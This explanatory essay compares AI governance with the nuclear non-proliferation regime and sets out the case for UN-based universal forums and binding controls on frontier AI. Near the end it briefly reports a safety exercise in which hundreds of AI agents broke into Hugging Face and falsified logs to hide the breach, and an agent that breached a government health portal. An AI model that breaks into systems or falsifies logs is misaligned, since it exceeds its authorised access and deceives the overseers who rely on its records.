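# The risk of a non-proliferation-style split in AI governance, and the case for universal forums under the UN

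## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the comparison with AI

AI governance means setting rules for who may build the most capable AI systems, which tests those systems must pass, and who is responsible for the damage when they go wrong. No single international body is in charge of it. Since 2023, governments have met at AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals, in December 2025. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In July 2026, the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which was open to all 193 member states.

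Some observers fear that these separate efforts will harden into a non-proliferation-style split, a division like the one that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) created in 1968. The NPT divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons, states that accept limits, and states that stay outside the rules. One proposed remedy is a universal forum, a standing meeting under the UN in which every state takes part on equal terms. Others prefer binding controls on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, or a coalition led by Washington or by Beijing, and some think that many overlapping bodies will be enough.

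People at the UN readily compare AI with nuclear weapons. When the Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, recalled that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern when it was founded, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. How far the comparison holds depends on the non-proliferation treaty's terms and record.

### The bargain in the treaty

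The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the NPT. The Americans submitted a draft in August 1965, and the Soviets submitted a rival one that September. The Soviet Union objected mainly to American plans to share nuclear weapons within NATO, which it thought would put them within reach of West Germany. The two governments eventually agreed on a common text. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

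Perhaps the most consequential line in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is in Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment under Article VIII, which any of the five can block.

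Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

Non-nuclear-weapon states must also conclude an agreement under Article III with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. These checks, called safeguards, cover nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, in every peaceful nuclear activity on the state's territory or under its control. No party to the treaty may supply such material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

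In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states know that their neighbours have made the same promise and face the same inspectors. Article IV adds an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which better-equipped parties undertake to help others develop, especially in developing countries. Under Article VI, every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

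These promises are not equally firm. A state that joins without nuclear weapons has to start negotiating its inspection agreement by a fixed date and bring it into force within eighteen months. Article VI sets no timetable beyond "at an early date", and it provides no inspectors and no procedure for judging whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The five nuclear-weapon states accept no inspections under Article III. Much of the later dispute over the treaty is about this difference.

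Under Article X, a party can leave the treaty by giving three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty also had an initial term of twenty-five years, after which the parties were to decide how long to extend it. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer use a coming expiry date as leverage over the nuclear-armed states.

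### The states outside, and the suppliers' club

The UN counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993 but then suspended it. North Korea declared itself out of the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other parties still disagree over its legal status under the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, has not joined either, but it is not suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

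Apart from South Sudan, every state that refused the treaty or withdrew from it now has nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. This is mostly because governments that wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons, which members give up, stayed out or left, not because being outside the treaty led them to acquire weapons.

In May 1974 India exploded a device that it called peaceful, using nuclear imports obtained for civilian purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group traces its origin to that explosion. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, authorised secret diplomacy among the exporting countries. The Wilson Center recounts that the French had misgivings and joined only after he gave them assurances. France was not a party to the NPT at the time. Seven suppliers met in London in 1975, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

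The Group now has 48 member governments. Any government that exports the relevant goods may apply, but unlike the treaty, the Group admits a new member only if every existing member agrees. Members also agree on lists of goods to control, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes two. The first, published in 1978, covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plant, and buyers must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The second covers industrial goods such as machine tools and lasers. Members added it in 1992, after they discovered how close Iraq, a party to the NPT, had come to a weapon with the help of such goods. In 2004 they gave themselves the power to stop any export they suspect is going to a weapons programme, even if the item is not on a list.

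The Group's guidelines are voluntary. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the Group's 34 members at the time had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments. But Reitmann notes that many countries outside the Group follow the guidelines, partly to meet their obligations under a 2004 Security Council resolution.

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation. According to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the members met in Vienna to discuss an American draft and adopted it by consensus. Under the terms in the Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, to control its exports according to the Group's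 lists, to keep enrichment technology from states that lack it, and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members may sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civilian plants, even though its military programme stays closed to inspectors. The Group agreed to consult India but gave it no vote.

*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the decision as an end to India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The same day, Kimball (2008), who runs the Arms Control Association, called it a non-proliferation disaster. He argued that India's promises were political and in no way equal to the legal obligations of treaty members, that foreign fuel for India's power stations would free its scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond in kind.

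Kimball's complaint about fairness seems hard to answer. India received the trade that the treaty offers in return for accepting its duties, though it had never accepted them. But the waiver also brought inspectors into Indian plants and tied a large holdout to export rules it had been free to ignore. Whether one thinks the waiver opened a gap in the regime or covered an older one depends on whether one thinks India would otherwise have given way, and after thirty-four years there was little sign of that.

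The exception led to further requests. India sought full membership of the Group, and Pakistan applied in May 2016, arguing that it too had the credentials. According to the Arms Control Association, China was the only member at that June's meeting to oppose admitting India unless it signed the NPT. China wanted one set of criteria for all non-members, and because the Group decides by consensus, its objection was enough to block India's admission.

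### Did it work?

The case for the treaty usually starts with a forecast John F. Kennedy made at a press conference on 21 March 1963. Asked whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same answer he raised the upper figure to 25. There are now nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a handful of bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil and also joined.

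The gap between forecast and outcome is large, but not all of it is due to the treaty. Kennedy made his forecast five years before the NPT existed, while arguing for a test ban, so he had no reason to forecast low. Nobody can know how many countries would have built weapons in the 1970s without the treaty. American military guarantees to West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and the expense of a weapons programme, would have held some governments back in any case. Unlike alliances or cost, the treaty gave nervous governments a way to find out what their neighbours were doing, so they had less reason to build a bomb just to be safe.

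The best-known argument against the treaty concerns Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment, and built Pakistan's programme on them. From the late 1980s he and a ring of middlemen sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received a weapon design. The trade became public in late 2003, when Libya renounced its programme, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

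The Khan network, which people often cite as proof that outsiders undermine a regime, partly supports that claim. Pakistan had never signed the NPT, so it had never promised to attach safeguards to its exports. But all three buyers were parties to the treaty when they bought. The designs had leaked from a company in western Europe, and workshops in member countries, including Malaysia, made parts. The network needed an outsider as its hub and many insiders as customers and suppliers. A regime with no outsiders would have made Khan's business harder but might not have stopped it.

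The treaty also deals with disarmament. Its parties meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The eleventh review conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, as did those of 2015 and 2022. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. The Iranians refused it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on their inspected nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to submit the text for adoption. Russia, China and Iran also blocked an attempt to save just the passages on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's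 *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The earlier drafts show a dispute over disarmament that drew less attention than the one over Iran but bears more directly on the treaty's bargain. The official account, the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first and last drafts: the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that are modernising or enlarging their arsenals, a successor to the expired US-Russian arms treaty New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their differences, had worked together to cut the more specific commitments. Six non-nuclear-weapon states, Brazil, Egypt,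 Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained afterwards that they had shown flexibility and had expected more of it from the five.

Resentment of this kind can give a state a reason to leave the treaty. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal. In the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, they complain of "structural discrimination", of Article IV benefits that never arrived, and of inspections that, in their view, had served only to identify targets. They do not mention that the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that legislators had already drafted and registered exit bills by November 2025, and that a senior lawmaker said at the time that parliament would act as soon as the state decided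 to leave. If Iran leaves, it will be the second country to do so, after North Korea.

Failed review conferences are a rather poor measure of the treaty's health, because they work by consensus and a single government can block the final document. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces occupied. The treaty's obligations stay in force even when a conference fails, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out on the closing day, though she also urged the parties to take three failures in a row "very seriously". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through is weak.

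The favourable and unfavourable readings are less opposed than they sound, because the first is based on the number of states with nuclear weapons and the second on whether the bargain was kept. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, accepts both, holding that the treaty has been central to preventing proliferation but that progress on disarmament has been far harder to achieve. That seems right. Most non-nuclear-weapon states have thought the deal unfair for decades but have stayed in it, probably because they most fear a nuclear-armed neighbour, which the treaty has mostly prevented. Iran's complaint that membership has made it less safe is more dangerous.

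### Three meanings of "split"

Writers who warn of a split in AI governance mean different things by it, and the nuclear comparison fits some of those meanings much better than others.

A split can mean unequal classes inside a single regime, where every state signs the same document but only some may have the technology. The NPT works this way, and it is unusual in writing the inequality into its text, with a cutoff date. No treaty lists the states that may train frontier AI models, so the inequality in AI is one of means. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". He is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he has had to represent this grievance himself. The inequality would become a legal one only if governments restricted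 frontier AI to the states that already had it. That prospect is one reason why proposals for an NPT or an atomic agency for AI make some governments uneasy. Other critics, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), think the model is a bad fit.

"Split" can also mean members against outsiders, and the nuclear regime has two examples that people tend to confuse. The NPT is open to all states under Article IX, so India, Israel and Pakistan are outside it by their own choice. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits only states that its members accept, so a country can apply and wait for years. The AI coalitions look more like the suppliers' group than the treaty. When Oweke (2026) worries about "exclusive multilateral clubs" in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, his outsiders are states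 that nobody invited. A forum open to all would help those states much more than it would help governments that have looked at the rules and refused them.

The last kind of split is into rival blocs, each with its own rules, suppliers and followers, which is what most people picture when they think of Washington and Beijing. Oweke expects something like this if the UN effort fails, with governance splintering along geopolitical and economic lines. The NPT is not an example of such a split, because it put the two Cold War superpowers on the same side. Washington, Moscow and London were its joint depositaries, the governments that hold the official copies. Washington and Moscow were still on the same side in May 2026, when all five nuclear-weapon states trimmed the disarmament section together while some of them were denouncing one another over Iran and Ukraine.

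Unlike the NPT, one Cold War technology regime was divided by bloc. Western governments kept a common list, known as Co-Com, of strategic goods that they would not sell to communist countries. Kennedy defended it at the same 1963 press conference, but admitted that trading nations always pressed to dilute it. A coalition that denies advanced chips to a rival resembles Co-Com much more than the NPT.

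An American camp and a Chinese camp in AI would therefore not strictly be a non-proliferation-style split. For anyone who fears rival camps, the NPT is closer to an encouraging precedent, since two hostile powers agreed on a rule because both preferred it to the alternative. People in countries that would be placed in the lower class, or shut out of the suppliers' club, have the most to fear from a repeat of the NPT.

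### Where the positions part

Supporters of a universal forum, of binding controls, of coalitions and of overlapping bodies disagree somewhat about values, but much of the argument depends on four questions of fact.

Summits, coalitions and national laws on AI can multiply without contradicting one another, and a government may belong to several bodies at once. The fear of a split is premature if this is the usual state of affairs, but it may come late if governments are having to choose sides.

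The NPT's inspections work because uranium and plutonium are scarce physical substances that inspectors can measure and seal. Binding controls on AI need an equivalent to these materials, and so does any coalition that hopes to keep a lead by withholding technology. The usual candidate is compute, meaning the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their models.

The Khan network suggests that states outside the treaty can create gaps for everyone else, and that technology also leaks from member states. Whether states outside an AI forum would create similar gaps depends on what they could do with the technology that members could not, and on whether joining would change their behaviour.

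The NPT's parties accepted binding duties and inspections in one generation, but later failed three times in a row to agree on a final document assessing how those duties were being carried out. A universal forum for AI would bring together the same governments without a treaty to build on, so it is unclear what they could all agree on.

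## The case for a forum open to every state

The fullest statement of the case for a universal forum is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened the body in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served as individuals rather than on behalf of governments or employers. The report came out in September 2024, the same month that governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital matters. The Compact included two of the body's proposals, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to all states.

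Diplomats, think tanks and groups of developing countries have since added to the case. The argument is that AI does harm across borders, that rules bind only the states that join them, that states join rules they helped to write, and that only the UN includes every state. Some of these claims are stronger than others.

### From cross-border harm to a universal forum

Companies get the minerals for their chips and the data for training their models from all over the world, and they sell access to the models almost everywhere. When a model causes harm, the injured person, the business that installed the model and the laboratory that trained it may be under three different governments, none of which can trace the whole chain of decisions alone. The Advisory Body therefore wants governments to be able to detect and respond to incidents across jurisdictions. Oweke points out that more than eighty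 countries are working on AI strategies or laws based on different philosophies. He thinks this makes it more likely that a system sold across borders will produce inconsistent results and that nobody will be clearly responsible for the harm.

By itself, this shows only that governments need to cooperate, which they could do in pairs or small groups. The case for including every state rests on uncertainty about which states will be involved. A general-purpose model may be in use in a hundred countries when it fails, and governments that have never discussed AI with each other would then have to improvise a response.

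A country's rules apply to companies that operate on its territory or sell in its market, and a treaty binds only the states that have joined. If some governments demand costly safety tests and others do not, developers have a reason to move to the more lenient countries, and the stricter governments have a reason to relax their rules. The Advisory Body fears such a "race to the bottom" and thinks the pressure towards it is greater without the UN's universal membership. In its members' view, a red line in AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only if the whole world accepted it and somebody monitored compliance.

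They also conceded a limit to this step in a footnote. An AI system of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so more countries can build or run it. But the most advanced systems get more expensive, and those are "arguably the most important to control". Only a few governments therefore need to agree on rules for frontier systems, and they could in principle do so without the rest. The case for including every state is stronger for abilities that were at the frontier a few years ago and have since become cheap. It also assumes that states outside an agreement undermine its rules, which the nuclear record supports only in part, since all three of Khan's customers were inside the treaty.

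Supporters also argue that states follow rules better when they have helped to write them. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Its members accepted that clubs made sense while governments were still experimenting. But they argued that clubs eventually defeat their own purposes, because discussions that most of the world did not attend cannot produce compatible rules and a shared understanding of AI safety worldwide. They added that governments that disagree may notice threats that like-minded ones miss.

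A small group of states can write the rules first and let others join later. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, lets non-members adhere to its AI principles, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is open to states beyond Europe. The Advisory Body doubted that this approach would bring countries in fast enough, or give the rules enough legitimacy, to keep pace with the spread of the technology.

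The non-proliferation treaty is an awkward precedent for this step. Almost every state joined a text that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted, and most have stayed in it despite their complaints. States will evidently accept rules written by others if they get enough in return. Having a say in the rules probably matters less for whether a state signs than for how willingly it complies once they become a burden.

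Oweke sees the UN as the only platform through which every country can take part in shaping global rules, and says this draws developing countries to it despite the deadlock in the Security Council and the shortage of money for the UN's development work. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a study for New York University's Center on International Cooperation (CIC) supported by the Norwegian government, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster than the UN on technical standards. They support the UN because it can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people who live with the results. They argue that rules written by clubs or markets will reflect the balance of power among the few who already have the technology.

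The AI summits, the obvious alternative to a UN forum, have attracted many governments and much attention, but each host chooses the subject. Oweke recounts that the British summit in 2023 was about the risks of frontier AI, the Paris summit in 2025 turned to investment and adoption, and the New Delhi summit in 2026 tried to focus on the concerns of developing countries. Attendance and signatories also change. The Advisory Body noted that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration of the British summit but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. A UN forum has a fixed membership, known procedures and a body of law that its members can appeal to, from the UN Charter to the human rights treaties. Governments that distrust one another also meet there routinely, which the Advisory Body thought would be useful in a crisis.

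Its members called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" because the interests of states diverge too far. They proposed instead a place to compare practices, report serious incidents and work towards compatible rules. The drawback is that a forum of 193 states may agree only on what no state objects to. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, acknowledges that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy is also the source of its greatest difficulty, because it makes it hard for states to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

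### The argument from dependence

Many developing countries also want a universal forum because they expect to run their economies on foreign technology governed by rules they did not write. This reason would hold even if AI never caused harm across borders.

Camelli and de Mooij take their figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work. India has at least five computing hubs and Japan at least four, and more than 150 countries have none. Renting computing power is possible but expensive. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on computing for a single three-month training run, many times what owning the chips would have cost.

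Oweke explains the political reaction by comparing it to a dispute over tax. The OECD negotiated a "two-pillar solution" on how countries divide the right to tax multinational companies. Many developing countries think the division is unfair and are now pursuing a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation at the UN instead. Indebted countries have likewise sought a platform for borrowers, to counter a debt system that creditors largely run. In both cases, governments found it painful trying to repair arrangements that others had already put in place. They see taking AI to the UN now as a way to avoid doing the same in twenty years.

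The tax parallel explains the motive well but is less comforting as a forecast. Camelli and de Mooij cite the same tax convention as a warning, because its coexistence with the OECD's scheme has raised worries about duplication and fragmentation, which a universal forum is supposed to reduce. Governments also have more to bargain with in tax, since a state can tax activity on its own territory whatever the OECD has decided. A state without chips or laboratories can offer its market, its data and perhaps its minerals, but a large AI power can make a separate deal with each country. This gives such countries a reason to act together, though it also makes it harder for them to do so.

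Developing countries want a forum to give them access to AI as well as a voice in the rules. In January 2026 the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, told the Dialogue's organisers that it was concerned about missing infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and asked that governments stay in charge of the process. In a May 2026 brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, writing in their own names, reported the bloc's position and went further. They argue that the growing number of AI meetings has marginalised the priorities of many developing countries, and that access to AI has to be the central issue. They want finance for data centres, transfer of technology and training, and they want every part of the Dialogue's agenda to cover these needs, rather than a single session.

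They support the demand with cost figures. A data centre in the Asia-Pacific region costs $5–6 million per megawatt at the lower end, and one in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more per megawatt than the global average. In hot climates, shorter service intervals often push maintenance costs 15 to 25 per cent above those in temperate regions. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres partly answered the demand by calling for a $3 billion global fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The Advisory Body had estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, a total equal to less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023.

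These sums would help somewhat with training and research, but would not free any country from American and Chinese suppliers. The Advisory Body acknowledged this, describing its aim as "putting a floor under the AI divide". A forum has no money of its own to provide hardware, but it can address the other half of the complaint, that countries adopt rules they did not help to write.

### What the General Assembly set up

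Governments spent the first eight months of 2025 negotiating how the Dialogue and the Panel would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply through an open call. The secretary-general then recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must declare their financial, professional and personal interests. The resolution creating the Panel was adopted by consensus, but the appointments went to a vote on 12 February 2026. According to the South Centre, 117 states voted in favour, with two against and two abstentions.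 One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed country. At its first meeting, in March, the Panel chose Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada.

The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may tell governments what studies have found about, say, the ability of AI models to help with cyberattacks, and how confident researchers are in those findings, but they may not tell governments to restrict the models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the Advisory Body's precedents, is the best-known example of this division of labour. This division lets governments that disagree about policy accept the same evidence, and it protects the scientists from being accused of legislating. The drawback is that someone else has to decide what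 policies should follow from the evidence.

That is meant to happen in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society. It takes place once a year, for up to two days, next to some existing UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The General Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries;
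- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI;
- interoperability, or the fitting together of different national rules;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Each year the Assembly's president picks two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary, which no government has to agree to.

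The resolution is narrower than the seven proposals the Advisory Body made the year before.

| Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | A panel with one annual summary report, plus thematic briefs if it sees a need |
| A policy dialogue twice a year, where states could share serious AI incidents | A dialogue once a year; incidents are not among its listed subjects |
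| An exchange for technical standards | No exchange; compatibility of national approaches is a subject for discussion |
| A network of centres offering training, data and computing power | No network; UN agencies should consider the Panel's and Dialogue's work in their own programmes |
| A global fund for AI | No fund; donors may help pay for delegates' travel and the running of both bodies |
| A framework for AI training data | No framework; open data is a subject for discussion |
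| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | No new office; staff support "within existing resources" |

The UN already had an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which began work in January 2025. But the lack of new money matters for a body whose case rests on inclusiveness, because a poor country's participation could depend on a donor paying for its delegation's flights.

The more important omission is military AI, which neither the resolution nor the two bodies cover. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that negotiators wrote this limit explicitly into the draft in late June 2025, and the Advisory Body had also recommended a focus on civilian uses. The limit probably made consensus easier, but it keeps weapons, the part of the subject closest to what the non-proliferation treaty covers, out of the universal forum. Delegates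 will also have trouble saying where civilian AI ends, since the same model can often write a company's software and find weaknesses in a rival state's networks.

### From Geneva to the Compact's review

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance formally launched in New York on 25 September 2025 (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, 2025). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September that identified four areas where views were converging. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

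The General Assembly asked Williams and Cha, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, to consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, a task their predecessors did not have. This is the only point in the design at which states have to agree on anything about AI itself. The result feeds into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In Oweke's view, this sequence of summary, consultation and review distinguishes the Dialogue from the summits, whose declarations don't feed into any particular process.

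Sources differ on when the review will happen. The South Centre brief gives 2027, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. The General Assembly specified only its eighty-second session, which will run from September 2027 to September 2028. Oweke's range is therefore safer to rely on, as the review could happen in 2027 only in the last months of the year. It could come as little as four months after the New York meeting, or more than a year after it.

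It is also unclear what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. Under its resolution, states "may" consider the future of the two bodies at the review, but the resolution neither sets an expiry date nor guarantees that the bodies will continue. The Panel's members have terms that run until early 2029.

### What supporters want the forum to become

Camelli and de Mooij have the most detailed plan. They want the first two Dialogues to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework text under which governments would gather the scattered initiatives that already exist. It has three parts, on managing risks, sharing benefits and aligning rules, and six annexes, two for each part:

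- a common way of testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for what developers must disclose;
- a declaration on AI and information, covering the labelling of synthetic media, the duties of online platforms during elections, and human responsibility for what AI systems communicate;
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, with regional hubs and a voluntary trust fund;
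- minimum standards for governments' own use of AI, including what they buy from contractors;
- a mechanism for interoperability, with a minimum of documentation for every country and templates by which countries could recognise one another's procedures;
- a paper from the secretary-general on how to coordinate the many existing bodies, with options such as a council or a global observatory.

The annex on interoperability best illustrates the approach. Each government would keep its own law, but if all governments asked developers for the same basic documents about a model and its risks, a regulator in Nairobi could read a file prepared for Brussels, and developers would not have to start again in each market. Camelli and de Mooij would leave technical standards to the bodies that write them now and have the UN work out which national requirements are equivalent.

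The study sets out a 24-month timetable. Consultations would settle the outline in the first six months, expert meetings would fill it in over the next year with help from the Scientific Panel, and governments would negotiate a text in the last six months and send it to the General Assembly. If the 24 months began with the study's publication in January 2026, the negotiation would run from July 2027 to January 2028, after the New York Dialogue and close to the start of the review.

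Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, so states would have to either expand the consultations that Williams and Cha will hold from "common understandings" to a full text with annexes, or give the Dialogue a new mandate at the review. The proposed declaration on information is also ambitious. It would set enforceable expectations for platforms, although governments disagree about what counts as disinformation and some of them produce it. Camelli and de Mooij reply that climate, migration and health advanced only after states had combined scattered initiatives into a single agreement with annexes. That is a generous reading of the record, since the UN's 2018 global compact on migration is not legally binding.

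Other supporters have less definite aims. Narayanan and Danish, in the South Centre brief, care more about delivery than about a new text. They would like developing countries to host the third and later Dialogues, and mention the difficulty of getting visas for Geneva and New York. The Assembly would first have to change the terms of reference, which name only those two cities. Oweke describes several possible results of the review. Governments could decide that the Dialogue should end with a negotiated outcome, open talks on an international legal instrument on AI, or judge the Panel and the Dialogue ineffective and shut them down.

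The Advisory Body considered a stronger option, an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against recommending it. Some of the organisations it consulted had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It listed developments that might change this: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems in use that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of what it called "superintelligence".

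They also saw that waiting for such signs could mean responding too late, so they proposed that the scientific panel watch for them. The Panel that governments later created can report that one of these developments has arrived, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend what to do about it.

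## The case for binding controls on the most capable AI

Two years after the Advisory Body decided against recommending an AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution with some of those powers. Incidents involving AI had meanwhile given the leaders new reasons to worry. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

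Some of the leading companies have asked for limits too. In June 2026 Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could keep pace. Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing AI down worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. A worldwide slowdown is hard to achieve because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it.

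Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to governments. Professional norms restrain researchers and companies only while the penalty for breaking them outweighs the gain, and with advanced AI the gain from taking a risk may outweigh any disapproval. National laws work better for how companies sell and use AI, but the three authors fear the same race to the bottom as the Advisory Body does over how companies build it. They conclude that some form of international governance is necessary.

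Those who want binding controls think the UN's Global Dialogue cannot provide them, but disagree about who should. Some would copy the non-proliferation treaty and use scarce chips to make countries comply. Others want the United States and China to reach an agreement before involving anyone else. A group of middle powers (states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) wants a new body under the UN.

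### Chips for countries that accept checks

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with national law. He proposes that each government monitor the companies on its territory that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, about five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He bases the threshold on computing power because governments often find out what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, and by then somebody may have stolen it.

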